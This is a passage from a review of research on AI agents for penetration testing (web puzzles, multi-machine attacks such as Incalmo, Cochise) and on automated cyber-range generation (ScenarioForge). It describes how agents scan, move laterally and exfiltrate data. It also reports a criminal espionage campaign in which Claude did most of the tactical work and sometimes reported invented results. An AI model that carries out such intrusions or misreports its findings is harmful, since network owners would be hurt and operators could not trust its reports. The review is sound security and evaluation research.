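The researchers built three designs. The simplest was a single agent that explored, planned and attacked. The second added an evaluator, a model that could reject a proposed action before it ran. The third also had a planner, which explored the application and wrote an attack plan for the other two to follow. Each design ran three times per puzzle with GPT-5. For comparison, the general-purpose agent Claude Code ran once per puzzle with Claude Opus 4.5.

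All four systems solved 19 of the 30 puzzles. The simplest design with the older GPT-4.1 solved nine, so the choice of model mattered far more than the design. But the extra parts made the results more consistent. The single agent solved 12 puzzles in all three runs, while the version with a planner solved 16 in all three and cost about a third less.

The tie slightly overstates how well the hand-built designs did, because a puzzle counted as solved if any of their three runs succeeded. The best of them averaged about 17.7 puzzles per run, while Claude Code solved 19 in its only run. The models also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which scaffold was better.

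The systems failed on the same kinds of puzzle. They missed business-logic flaws because they looked for familiar technical errors instead of working out what the application was for. They also missed race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when two actions happen at nearly the same time. In the version with a planner, seven of the 11 failures occurred because the planner never identified the vulnerability. In the other four, the planner identified it correctly but the system still failed.

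Bouchari and colleagues suggest that the shared limit of 19 reflects fundamental weaknesses in how language models reason about security. A newer model soon cast doubt on that. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, on all 104 puzzles. They ran the full set twice with each of three models:

| Model in Codex | First run | Second run | Solved at least once |
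|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 |

GPT-5.5 missed only eight puzzles in each run. Even if all eight had been among Bouchari's 30, it would have solved 22 of them.

Dhakal and colleagues also compared Codex with the published scores of two specialised systems. With GPT-5, MAPTA, which divides the work among several agents, scored 77%, while Codex averaged 67%. With GPT-5.2, PentestGPT v2 scored 85% and Codex 80%. Specialised scaffolds therefore seem to help, but less than newer models, each of which raised Codex's score by about 12 percentage points. Adding security instructions to Codex's prompt lowered its score.

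The comparison with the specialised systems is approximate, because Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun those systems and had to repair about 40 of the puzzles before they would work. Still, both studies suggest that a general-purpose agent is hard to beat on short web tasks. In Active Directory, by contrast, NeuroSploit's specialised instructions made a large difference.

High scores on these puzzles also do not carry over to more realistic targets. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 with Codex in cyber ranges containing several machines. The agent solved only 16.1% of the web exploitation tasks, or 33.0% with more concrete hints.

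### The 300-server test

In June 2026 a group led by researchers at Fudan University tested 19 models on 300 vulnerable servers (Luo, Dai and colleagues, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*). Unlike the puzzle studies, this one measured whether an agent could gain remote control of a server that also ran services with no known flaws. The best model broke into 69.3% of the simpler servers.

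The researchers searched the public CVE records from 2015 to 2025 for flaws in free, open-source software that let an attacker run commands remotely. They kept 30 that they could reproduce reliably. For each flaw they built ten servers, all running as containers on one physical machine. Five had one secure service alongside the vulnerable one, and the other five had three. A program picked the secure services at random from a list of 14 common ones, and picked again if they conflicted or the combination already existed.

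The agent received the server's address and standard security tools. It had about 40 minutes or 40 steps, and a verifier checked whether it had gained control of the server. Luo and colleagues gave each model three attempts per server and counted the server as compromised if any attempt succeeded.

Gemini 3 Pro did best, scoring 69.3% on the servers with one secure service and 68.7% on those with three. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 68.0% and 66.0%, so the extra services made little difference to the best models. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-72B from 2024, scored 12.0% and 10.7%.

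These results show that agents could identify and attack a vulnerable service without being told what it was, but do not show that they could discover new flaws. The tools included a large library of ready-made attacks, so the agents mainly had to find the right one and set it up correctly. Gemini exploited a flaw published after its training data ended because the library contained an attack for it. The library had no suitable attack for some of the other flaws. The researchers attributed 46% of failures to limitations of the tools and 42% to the models' misuse of them.

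The number 300 also makes the test sound broader than it was, because ten servers with the same flaw are close to ten repetitions of the same problem. The paper's margins of error match those for 150 independent servers in each group, but each group contained only 30 different flaws, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

All 19 models were released in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might well score higher. On the other hand, the agents faced no defenders, and the test stopped at the first machine.

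### Repeated attempts and published solutions

Counting the best of several attempts can greatly raise a score. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three. In the Codex tests with GPT-5, the agent solved 70 puzzles (67%) in each of two runs. It solved 59 (57%) both times and 81 (78%) at least once. Its score therefore depends on the counting rule, and researchers can make this clear by publishing all three figures.

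The usefulness of repeated attempts depends on how easily someone can check the results. Happe describes a search in which OpenAI's o3 model found a particular flaw in the Linux operating system in eight of 100 runs. A company can pay for 100 runs if it has a reliable validator, but otherwise a person has to find the eight correct answers among the rest.

Hints also affect how often a model succeeds. In an early experiment discussed in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities with their descriptions and 7% without them.

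Published solutions are harder to control for. When XBOW first tested its agent in 2024, the puzzles were new, so no model could have seen them in training. XBOW published them that November with a distinctive marker so that AI developers can find the files and leave them out of training data, which works only if the developers cooperate. XBOW has not released official solutions, and Bouchari and colleagues also left their own solutions out of their public files.

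Dhakal and colleagues put a new random string in every puzzle before each run, so a model could not succeed by remembering the old one. It might still remember how the puzzle worked. Some of the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 may therefore come from familiarity with the puzzles, and the data are not enough to determine how much. Dhakal and colleagues suggest using unpublished puzzles, or changing the existing ones while keeping the underlying flaw. Lovelace and colleagues had the same problem because their practice machines are old and all have public solutions. They scored partial progress and read the agents' transcripts, but acknowledge that neither method can rule out memorisation.

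Testing on live websites largely avoids this problem, because nobody has published the answers, but it cannot show how many flaws the agent missed.

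## Incalmo: attacks that cross several machines

In the web puzzles and the 300-server test, the attacks ended at the first machine. Incalmo, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, lets a language model attack a network of dozens of machines without human help. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system reached at least one of its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the strongest earlier system did so in three. Incalmo relies on expert-written software for most of the technical work.

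### Why several machines are harder than one

In a network, an agent has to remember which machines it controls, which accounts work where, and which machines can reach which others. Singer and colleagues point out that a clue from one machine may mean nothing until the agent has run several commands on another. By then, thousands of lines of output may have followed it. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies in which agents often lost track of credentials, sessions and routes between stages.

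Errors also compound across the steps of an attack. If an agent completes each of *n* steps with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability *pⁿ*. With a 90% chance at each step, it completes a ten-step attack about 35% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
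| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

The steps of a real attack are not independent, which can make success more or less likely. An agent that notices a failure can try again. If the second try also has a 90% chance, the step succeeds 99% of the time and the ten-step chain 90% of the time. But a retry helps little if the cause of the failure remains, such as a misunderstanding of how a tool works.

Some steps also succeed or fail together. If many machines accept the same password, finding it once makes all the later moves easier. But an early mistake can spoil later steps. Happe and Cito note that an attack may crash its target, which closes every route through that machine, and that wrong password guesses can lock an account.

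The 90% may be too high, because single-step tests usually give the agent the right starting information. Multiplying these scores can therefore overestimate the chance of a complete attack, even though it ignores retries, which would raise that chance.

### How earlier systems failed

Before building Incalmo, Singer and colleagues tried existing systems on ten networks. The systems included PentestGPT, with a person typing its commands, and MITRE Caldera, which uses no language model. The best was ExpertPromptShell, a simple set-up in which a model issued commands directly, following instructions written with a security expert. It obtained some of the target data in only two of the ten networks.

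The researchers compared ExpertPromptShell's logs with solutions they had written themselves. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of its actions were irrelevant to the attack. Another 6% to 41% had a useful aim but used faulty commands. A faulty command can hinder an attack more in a network than on one machine, because an agent that fails to enter a machine can't find weaknesses in the machines reachable only through it.

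ExpertPromptShell also had no dependable way to control the machines it captured. It often repeated the original break-in to run each command, so every extra machine added another step that could fail. Its context also filled up. In one run, 108 commands produced 54,000 tokens of text, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file names.

PentestGPT had no such problem with length, because it gave up after six commands at most.

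### How Incalmo divides the work

In Incalmo the model never writes low-level commands. It writes short programs that request one of five tasks:

- scan a network
- move to another machine
- gain higher permissions
- search a machine for useful information
- copy data out of the network.

Conventional software carries out each task the model chooses. If the task is to move to a certain machine, for example, the software checks which known weaknesses might allow the move, selects a matching attack from a library and runs it. The model then receives the result or an error and chooses the next task.

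Three services support the model and the task software. The first is a database of the machines, services and accounts found so far, which updates after every task. The model can query it for facts instead of keeping everything in its context. The second computes possible attack routes from that database. It works with whatever the attacker currently knows, whereas older attack-graph tools often needed a complete map of the network in advance. The third keeps a connection open to each captured machine.

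One of the test networks imitates the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Claude Sonnet 4 first captured a web server from which it could go no further, then captured a second one and reached the databases from there. Incalmo took 54 minutes to copy the data from all 48 databases.

### Results in 40 networks

The researchers built the test networks themselves and published them as a benchmark, MHBench. Each network has 22 to 50 machines and 2 to 48 critical assets, either files to copy or machines to take over completely. The researchers laid out ten networks by hand, partly from reports of real attacks, and generated the other 30 with a program. A successful attack takes 5 to 104 tasks.

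Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell five times on each network, using Sonnet 4 and a 75-minute limit for both. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

| Measure | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
|---|---|---|
| At least one asset in at least one run | 37 networks | 3 networks |
| At least one asset in all five runs | 28 networks | 0 networks |
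| At least half the assets, over all runs | 21 networks | 0 networks |
| Every asset, over all runs | 9 networks | 0 networks |

The headline figure of 37 uses the most generous measure. The last two rows matter more for a penetration test, which has to be thorough. In 19 of the 40 networks, Incalmo obtained fewer than half the assets even after five attempts. In some runs the model took one asset and stopped, although it could have queried the route service for others.

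The results also show that repeated attempts on the same network are far from independent. Incalmo succeeded every time in 28 networks and never in three. Overall, at least about 75% of its runs must have succeeded. If every run had had that chance of success, all five runs would fail in about one network in 900.

The three failures had a common cause. In each of those networks, the attacker had to scan once from outside and again from a captured machine inside. The model did not seem to account for the fact that a scan can give different results from different places, so it repeated the mistake in further attempts.

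### Which parts mattered

The choice of model made less difference than whether it used Incalmo. Singer and colleagues tried Incalmo with ten models on ten of the networks, and each model succeeded on six to nine networks. On the Equifax network, the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 copied the data from every database with Incalmo, while the larger Sonnet 4 obtained one file without it. They could not test OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5 because the company's safeguards blocked the attacks.

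In a test without Incalmo's five high-level tasks, the models could still use the database and the route service. They could also call 19 ready-made smaller actions from the same library, so they did not have to write any attacks themselves. Even so, none of the ten models succeeded in any of the ten networks.

This suggests that, besides issuing faulty commands, the models failed to combine correct small actions. Incalmo's task software translates, but it also makes many of the smaller decisions in the attack, such as which known weakness to use and how to get the data out of the network.

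The database and route service mattered less. When the researchers hid them from the model but let the task software keep using them, the system succeeded in one to five fewer networks.

In another experiment, language models replaced the task software, with at most ten interactions per task. The system failed in all three networks tried when Sonnet 3.5 filled all five roles, but succeeded in all three when Sonnet 3.5 handled only the moves between machines. So a model could take over at least one difficult role while dependable software performed the rest.

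### What experts had to write first

Incalmo runs without human help, but only after considerable preparation. Its designers wrote the task software, the rules for finding routes, and the programs that turn tool output into database entries. They also connected the system to a library of known weaknesses and matching attacks, and wrote instructions describing what the model can request. For each network, the model also received a goal and some details, such as the range of external addresses.

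The layouts of the networks were new to Incalmo, but it could exploit only weaknesses covered by its library. In a June 2025 summary of the project, Anthropic acknowledged that the developers built some of the tools with the test scenarios in mind, and that attacking real networks would require new tools. The same group designed both the networks and the tools, which makes a good match between them more likely. The networks also had no defenders, so Incalmo could scan and copy files without anyone reacting.

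### Two other ways to divide the work

Wang and colleagues divide the work among a planner, an executor and a perceptor, but note that a language-model planner that can read raw output directly needs no separate perceptor. Their system, CheckMate, uses conventional software for much of the planning, while Cochise, the Active Directory prototype by Happe and Cito, leaves nearly everything to language models.

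| | Incalmo | CheckMate | Cochise (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Language model | Planning program, with a model choosing among its options | Language model that keeps a task tree |
| Executor | Expert-written software | Language-model agent following prepared instructions | Language model writing its own commands |
| Perceptor | Programs that fill a database | Fixed rules and a language model | Language models |
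| Prepared knowledge | Task software and a library of known attacks | Actions with stated conditions and results | Likely usernames and advice on tools |
| Test targets | 40 networks | 120 single applications | One Active Directory network |

#### CheckMate

Classical planning, the method behind CheckMate, represents the situation as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can start, and effects, which become true afterwards. For example, identifying the program behind a website may satisfy the precondition for every check written for that program. The planner can list all the available actions, so it doesn't overlook any or repeat one by accident.

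The standard method assumes that the planner knows each action's effects in advance. This doesn't work for a penetration test, because nobody knows what a scan will find. CheckMate marks such effects as undetermined. After the action has run, fixed rules or a language model read the output and add the new facts. The planner then updates its list of actions, and a model selects the next one.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on 120 vulnerable applications, 88% of CheckMate's attempts reached an interactive session on the target. On 20 tasks that both CheckMate and Claude Code could solve, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes per task, roughly half Claude Code's cost and time. In a consistency test with three attempts per task, CheckMate never failed, while Claude Code failed at least once on about a quarter of the tasks.

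Simpler additions to Claude Code also helped, but less than CheckMate did. The median cost per task was $1.43 for plain Claude Code, $1.11 when it kept a structured plan in a file, $0.86 when it could search descriptions of specialised tools, and $0.56 for CheckMate. This is good evidence that explicit planning saves money and makes results more consistent.

CheckMate's experiments are weaker evidence about networks, because each target was a single vulnerable application and many may have offered no route to a second machine. A planner that records conditions and effects should be useful for tracking accounts and routes, but the experiments did not test this. CheckMate also depends on prepared actions, so its planner cannot include a weakness in a plan if no action covers it.

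#### Cochise

The 2025 version of Cochise uses two language models. OpenAI's o1 maintains the task tree and picks the next task. GPT-4o then writes commands, runs them on a Linux machine inside the network and reads the results, for up to ten rounds per task. The software then clears GPT-4o's memory and sends o1 a summary, usually with the full output.

Happe and Cito ran the system six times, for two hours each time, on GOAD, the practice network on which PentestGPT v2 later captured four of five machines. Every run compromised at least one user account, and the average was 1.8. The system left an average of 6.5 promising leads per run that it had not followed up. Each run cost about $23.

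GPT-4o wrote invalid commands 35.9% of the time. If every command had to work the first time, a sequence of ten would succeed only about 1% of the time. Cochise got further because the executor read the error messages and corrected itself, and the planner suggested another approach when that failed. For instance, one password-cracking tool failed in 94% of attempts, but the model often switched to another.

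Recovery worked less well when the two models failed to share information. The planner sometimes gave the executor the task of cracking a password without including the encrypted password, so the executor had to search for it or capture it again. The executor also did not retain how to use a tool after a task ended, so it made the same mistakes in later tasks. In every run, the planner repeated at least one task, essentially unchanged, more than five times.

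Happe and Cito wrote much less in advance than Incalmo's designers, but they still gave Cochise some help. It began inside the network with a list of likely usernames. Its instructions named the address range to attack, banned some slow or disruptive methods and explained how to avoid common errors with certain tools. They did not list GOAD's weaknesses. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the network's published solutions and found none.

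The models could read ordinary text for clues, which a conventional scanner does not do. They found login details in a script on a shared drive. They also noticed that the usernames came from *Game of Thrones* and suggested passwords on the same theme. A fixed library of attacks might miss clues like these unless someone had programmed it to look for them.

### An attack in which people kept the main decisions

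The laboratory systems ran without anyone approving each stage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real criminal operation in which human operators stayed involved. Anthropic estimates that its Claude model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that the operators contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

The operators chose the targets and decided when to go from reconnaissance to an attack, whether to use stolen accounts to move further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The operators also had to check the model's output, because it sometimes included exaggerated or invented results.

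Anthropic inferred the share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, so it measures activity. It is weak evidence of how much the campaign depended on each decision, because ten minutes of human approval can matter more than hours of scanning.

### Do stronger models still need the extra software?

Incalmo's main results come from models released by mid-2025, and newer models can do some of the work its software was written for. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Equifax network with only a command line and standard security tools. It succeeded in two of five trials, whereas the older Sonnet 3.5 had given up without finding the targets. But without Incalmo, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model succeeded on "a minority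 of the networks".

A later model did better, though still unevenly. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on eight MHBench scenarios, using a general-purpose security scaffold that some of them develop. In one-hour sessions, the model captured 67 of 164 flags (hidden strings that mark progress), or 41%, including every flag in four of the smaller scenarios. This result cannot be compared directly with Incalmo's 37 out of 40, because Incalmo needed only one asset in the best of five runs to succeed.

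They also repeated two scenarios with AI agents defending the network. The attacker captured nothing, whether each machine had its own defender or one defender controlled them all. But in the larger network, the defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, which few real companies could accept.

The strongest case for simpler software comes from a newer version of Cochise with only 630 lines of code. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, count about 4,900 in Incalmo's core. They ran the newer Cochise five times with each of two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model took over all three GOAD domains in three runs and at least one domain in the other two. Gemini cost $1.75 an hour and Opus $21.35.

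The improvement since 2025 is large, but the models were not the only change. The new version also has a separate store for findings and compromised accounts, which addresses the earlier loss of information. In pilot runs, an even simpler general-purpose agent broke into GOAD but did not go on to a multi-stage attack. Those runs used only one combination of agent and model, so they do not show that every minimal scaffold would fail.

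The Cochise result need not conflict with dos Santos's finding that NeuroSploit's prepared playbooks made a large difference on the same network, because the two studies measured different things. An agent can take over all three domains by finding one working route to each, while dos Santos counted how many of the possible attack paths the models covered. Current models may still need playbooks to find most of GOAD's weaknesses, even if they no longer need them to take control of the network.

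GOAD is also a fairly easy target by now. Happe and Cito compare it to the badly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company, and say it leaves little room to measure further progress. A recent model can still fail most of the time on harder networks. *RangeFactory* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Luna, one of four models tested on generated networks that link known vulnerabilities, completed only 23.5% of the attacks even when told which services to target.

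Better models have therefore reduced the need for experts to write out each attack and made it easier to recover from bad commands. They have not clearly removed the need to store accounts and routes outside the model, or to stop it from pursuing one idea for too long. Deng and colleagues' complexity barriers are failures of this kind. Settling how much of Incalmo is still needed would require running a current model with and without it on all 40 networks, with the same time limit and scoring.

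Extra software may stay useful even if the strongest models no longer need it to succeed. Happe and Cito expect it to help smaller models, which some organisations prefer because they can run them privately. The software can also record every action and block those outside the agreed scope. A system like Incalmo can restrict the model to a short list of permitted tasks, which is much harder when the model can type any command.

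## ScenarioForge: from a written request to a working exercise

The agents described so far all needed a target, and building a realistic one takes a lot of work. Experts spent up to 30 person-months preparing two attack paths for a three-day defence exercise in 2025, according to *AEGIS* (2026). ScenarioForge, a system from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at El Paso, automates part of that work. A user describes an exercise in ordinary language, and the system builds the network and checks that it runs.

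Language models can easily write a convincing description of an exercise, but problems appear when someone tries to deploy it. Acosta, Kotal and Piplai (2026) point out in *ScenarioForge* that a model may name software that the cyber range does not have, combine incompatible versions, or set a goal that nobody can check.

### Why a description is not enough

Even an accurate account of a real attack leaves out much of what an exercise designer needs. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *AutoSUT*, measured how much is missing from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that many designers use. All 691 current techniques for company networks list a platform, such as Windows or Linux, but none has an entry in the field for detailed system requirements. Among the software entries, 97.6% lack a version number or standard product identifier.

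The designer therefore has to choose the versions, settings and network layout. Barbieri and colleagues kept everything the catalogue specified, varied the rest, and got several different environments that all fitted the same documented campaign.

A model that writes an exercise fills these gaps with guesses, which may each be sensible but not work together. Models have the same problem with ordinary cloud systems. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) reports that model-written setup files can look valid but fail to deploy. Detailed error messages raised success rates by 28.1% to 51.0%, compared with 4.6% to 17.6% for general feedback.

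Some evaluations of generated exercises don't test whether the exercise starts. *Evaluating ASCERT*, for instance, judges a scenario generator by how well it reproduces real attacks and how consistently it responds to the same input, so a scenario that never starts could still do well on both.

### Specifications written by hand

Automatic range building is older than language models. In *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL*, Costa, Russo and Armando (2020) wanted to give trainees more variety. Designing a network by hand took so long that ranges reused the same few. The Michigan cyber range, for example, had a single virtual infrastructure, a fictional town called Alphaville.

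VSDL is a language for stating what a network must contain. A designer might require a server with a certain operating system and more than 200 GB of disk space, or a phone that moves to another network partway through the exercise. The software turns these requirements into logical constraints, and a solver searches for a network that meets all of them. If it finds one, the software writes the scripts that build it. If it finds none, the requirements either contradict one another or exceed the available computing resources. CRACK, a related language described in *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020), also checks a hand-written design for errors before deploying it.

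These checks find contradictions in the written specification, but they can't detect a program that crashes when it starts. The designer also still has to learn the language and write out every requirement.

### Starting from plain language

In 2025 two research groups used language models to write the specification. *ARCER* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2025) writes configuration files for CyRIS, an existing program that creates ranges. Models have little built-in information about CyRIS, so ARCER searches the CyRIS manual and example files and gives the model the relevant passages. The model then corrects any errors found by a syntax checker.

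On ten simple requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone never produced a correct file, even with notes on the syntax. With the retrieved passages, it succeeded six times. The full system, which could also ask the user for missing details, succeeded all ten times.

The researchers then tried 20 harder requests. ARCER produced valid files for 18 of them within three attempts, but only four were valid at the first attempt. Experts compared the 18 files with the requests and found mistakes in five, leaving 13 of the 20 requests with no known error. Two of the mistakes affected an important feature, such as a simulated attack. The syntax checker could not have found the five mistakes, because it does not check whether a valid file describes the requested network.

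ARCER also cannot tell in advance whether CyRIS supports a request. For example, CyRIS offers only one network layout, so a request for a different one can produce a file that fails during deployment. People also had to cut the documentation down to 28 relevant pages before the system could use it.

*AgentCyTE* (Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) used the Common Open Research Emulator (CORE), which imitates a whole network in software. Three of its four authors later built ScenarioForge. In the group's first trials, only 38.3% of model-written scenarios ran, despite careful prompting. In a later test, three models wrote a valid file on the first attempt 17% to 28% of the time.

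When given the error message, the model tended to repeat the failed edit. AgentCyTE instead has the model propose several explanations for an error, tries a fix for each and keeps the most promising one. With up to six rounds of repair, the models produced valid networks from scratch 84% to 94% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but the test checked only whether the file matched CORE's required format. Rodriguez and colleagues had not yet connected the repair loop to a running network. They concluded that the models had learned formatting rules, such as which words a field accepts, without understanding what the rules were for.

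Lee, Ismail and Roberts (2026), in *Generation and Validation of Configuration Management Code for Cyber Range Environments*, use one language model to write the files and a second to check them. This check is easy to add to any system, but the second model may share the first one's mistaken assumptions. In PentesterLab's example, most findings were still false after a second agent had checked them.

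### Making sure there is a way through

An exercise can be impossible to complete even if its network runs properly, for instance when the password for a server is stored on that same server. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) describes software that prevents this through the order in which it builds the exercise, without using a language model.

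A person first describes the types of subsystem a network may contain, such as a web server with two client machines, along with their possible software and weaknesses. A program called a model finder then lists the arrangements that fit this description. It can generate 15,552 different networks with five subsystems and 11.5 million with 12.

To turn a network into an exercise, the software adds locks and keys, an idea borrowed from video games. A lock is a barrier at a router, and its key might be a password. After placing the locks, the software temporarily removes them from its map, which splits the network into separate areas. It picks a starting area, hides a key there, and expands the area to include whatever lies behind the matching lock. It can then hide the next key anywhere in the expanded area, so the participant can always reach a key before needing it.

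In the paper's simulator, this guarantees that every exercise has a solution. On virtual machines, the guarantee holds only if each listed weakness has a working attack and that attack does not crash the machine or cut its connections. People also have to write the scripts that install each service and weakness. Adding a weakness to the specification takes about a line, but whoever writes it must know what access the attack requires and what access it gives.

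### One request, step by step

ScenarioForge combines a language model with conventional checks of this kind. It treats the model's output as a proposal, and other software determines what can be built.

Suppose an instructor asks for an office network with two routers, five hosts, a vulnerable web server, and an internal server that participants can log in to only after finding a password.

The software first picks out the fixed requirements, here the number of routers and hosts, which the model must follow. The model then fills in what the instructor left open. For example, it might put the internal server behind a firewall and hide the password in an exported chat log. The result is one structured file, which every later stage reads and updates. The model can edit the file but cannot start machines or run commands in the range.

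Next, the software matches each element to a component in its catalogue of installed components. In the version that Acosta and colleagues tested, the catalogue held 294 vulnerable services from Vulhub, a public collection of ready-made vulnerable environments. It also held 85 generators, small programs that create challenge material such as chat logs, passwords and login servers. The software assigns the web server a Vulhub entry that can run on the available hardware. The chat log and the internal server each get a generator, which supplies the hidden string and a procedure for retrieving it. If the instructor had insisted on a product missing from the catalogue, the process would stop here with an error naming that element.

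The software then puts the objectives in order. Breaking into the web server gives access to the chat log, the chat log contains the password, and the password opens the internal server. If the model had put the chat log on the internal server, participants would need the password to reach the log that contains it, and the software would reject the plan.

The instructor can now look at a preview of the network and change it. Each change goes back through the catalogue and dependency checks.

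To deploy the exercise, CORE creates the routers, hosts and firewall rules. ScenarioForge then starts the services in containers, which are lightweight packages that share the host computer's operating system. It also adds the chat log and starts any background traffic.

The last checks run on the live network. They confirm that the web server is running with the right port open and that the chat log is where it should be. They also test that the firewall allows a connection to the internal server from the approved machine and blocks connections from a sample of others.

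Finally, a script works through the objectives. It can log in to the internal server and retrieve the hidden string by itself, but it leaves breaking into the web server to a participant or a separate attack program. It keeps the hints and the solution for that step.

### The 226 prepared scenarios

Acosta and colleagues tested the full process on 226 fixed scenarios, which their software had expanded from 30 general specifications. Each network had 5 to 27 nodes. The scenarios contained 867 steps, each a single objective that can be checked; 457 involved a vulnerable service and 410 used generated material. Most scenarios had several steps, usually four, and the longest had ten.

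The researchers ran each scenario once. All 226 passed every stage, from building the file to checking the live network. Each run took between 74 seconds and about 12 minutes.

This is good evidence that ScenarioForge can reliably assemble complicated networks from parts that already work, but weaker evidence of how it handles new parts or unusual requests. The researchers had validated the catalogue beforehand and left out ten entries that depended on outside online services. They had also repaired several faults in CORE, including one that could make containers from different sessions collide.

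### The 50 matched requests

A separate test measured how well ScenarioForge turns written requests into networks. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, write 50 requests, which they finalized before testing began. The requests ranged from simple routed networks to combinations of firewalls, vulnerable services and background traffic. They averaged two or three routers and about seven hosts.

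Two models handled the requests inside ScenarioForge, GPT-5.6 Sol and the much smaller Qwen3.8, which anyone can download. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote CORE files directly, with five levels of written guidance. In the table, each level includes the guidance from the levels above it.

| Condition | Networks built (of 50) | Requested features present (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| ScenarioForge with Qwen3.8 | 50 | 160 |
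| ScenarioForge with GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone, request only | 4 | 88 |
| Example of the file structure added | 28 | 136 |
| Permitted node and service names added | 38 | 139 |
| Firewall vocabulary added | 38 | 146 |
| Guidance on containers added | 41 | 147 |

The example file helped most. Without it, 35 of the 50 files loaded as empty networks, which suggests that the frontier model's main difficulty was with CORE's format.

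Qwen3.8 did as well as the much larger model, so the surrounding software seems to matter more than model size on this task. Both models got full marks, though, so it is unclear how close they are, and harder requests might separate them.

To count as "built", a network only had to load in CORE and contain something. CORE did not start it. When the researchers started the 100 networks made with ScenarioForge, 46 of Qwen's and 47 of GPT's passed the live checks the first time. Of the other seven, one passed when rerun and six passed after the researchers swapped in components already known to run on that machine. The researchers did not start the networks that GPT-5.6 Sol had written alone, so the two sets can't be compared on how many worked.

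The comparison also favours ScenarioForge because the model working alone had no catalogue, no validation tool and no chance to correct its errors. Inside ScenarioForge, GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of about 41,000 tokens per request, enough for a dozen attempts at the roughly 3,200 tokens it used when working alone with the most guidance. Repair made a large difference in AgentCyTE, so it may account for much of the gap here too. A harder test would be to compare ScenarioForge with a general-purpose coding agent that could load its files into CORE and read the error messages. Agents of that kind did nearly as well as specialised systems on XBOW's web puzzles.

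Neither evaluation measured how often a new plain-language request becomes a complete exercise. The 50 requests covered routers, hosts, services, firewalls, vulnerable services and traffic, but not a sequence of objectives, and the researchers kept that feature switched off even when they started the networks. The 226 scenarios did include sequences of objectives, but they came from prepared specifications.

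### What the live checks leave untested

Slightly more than half of the 867 steps involve a vulnerable service. For these, the checks confirm that the container is on the right machine, that the necessary programs and ports are active, and that any files the attack needs are present. The checks show that the host is ready for an attack, but nobody has shown that the attack works in that network. The difference can be large. *RangeFactory* carries out the whole attack before accepting a network, and it kept only 1,148 of 1,840 candidates.

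The evidence is better for generated steps that use certain web, remote-login and network services, because the script can follow the intended solution and retrieve the hidden string. Steps that consist only of examining a file are again left to participants.

The complete route may fail even when every connection works. The paper's most detailed example has six objectives, two of which a participant can attempt only from a machine reached earlier. The software tested each of these connections separately but did not follow the full route a participant would take.

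The checks also follow the route the designer intended, so they can miss a shortcut. A missed shortcut matters less in a training session than in a test of an agent's ability.

### The work left to people

ScenarioForge can use only what is in its catalogue, so someone has to build and maintain that catalogue. The system can have a language model draft, test and repair a new generator before the user installs it. The researchers made all 85 generators this way. For vulnerable services they relied on Vulhub, whose contributors had already packaged them.

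The catalogue also limits the kinds of attack an exercise can include. Its vulnerable services run in containers, and most are web applications, databases or network software. Barbieri and colleagues could confidently assign only 19 of ATT&CK's 691 techniques to containers alone. Their rules were deliberately cautious, but even on the most generous reading, about 30% of the techniques need full virtual machines or shared company services. These include attacks on Active Directory, so a network like GOAD would need other kinds of components.

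An instructor still has to decide what participants should learn and how hard the exercise should be. Software can count objectives, and Skandylas and Asplund measure difficulty by the number of tasks. This count is a rough guide at best, because one task that requires a new idea can be harder than ten routine ones. Acosta and colleagues leave studies with participants for future work, so their results cover the networks but not what people learn from them.

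Drafts also need human review. The 160 features in the matched test were things a program can count, such as hosts and firewalls. A network can have the right number of each and still not serve the purpose of the request, as happened with some of ARCER's valid files. ScenarioForge's preview lets the instructor check for this before deployment.

Realism is harder to check automatically. ScenarioForge's background traffic, for example, is artificial data with markers that make it resemble web text, photos or video, and it contains no real conversations or work. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that ARCER does not assess realism or training value either, and warns of ranges that are "structurally correct but substantively limited".

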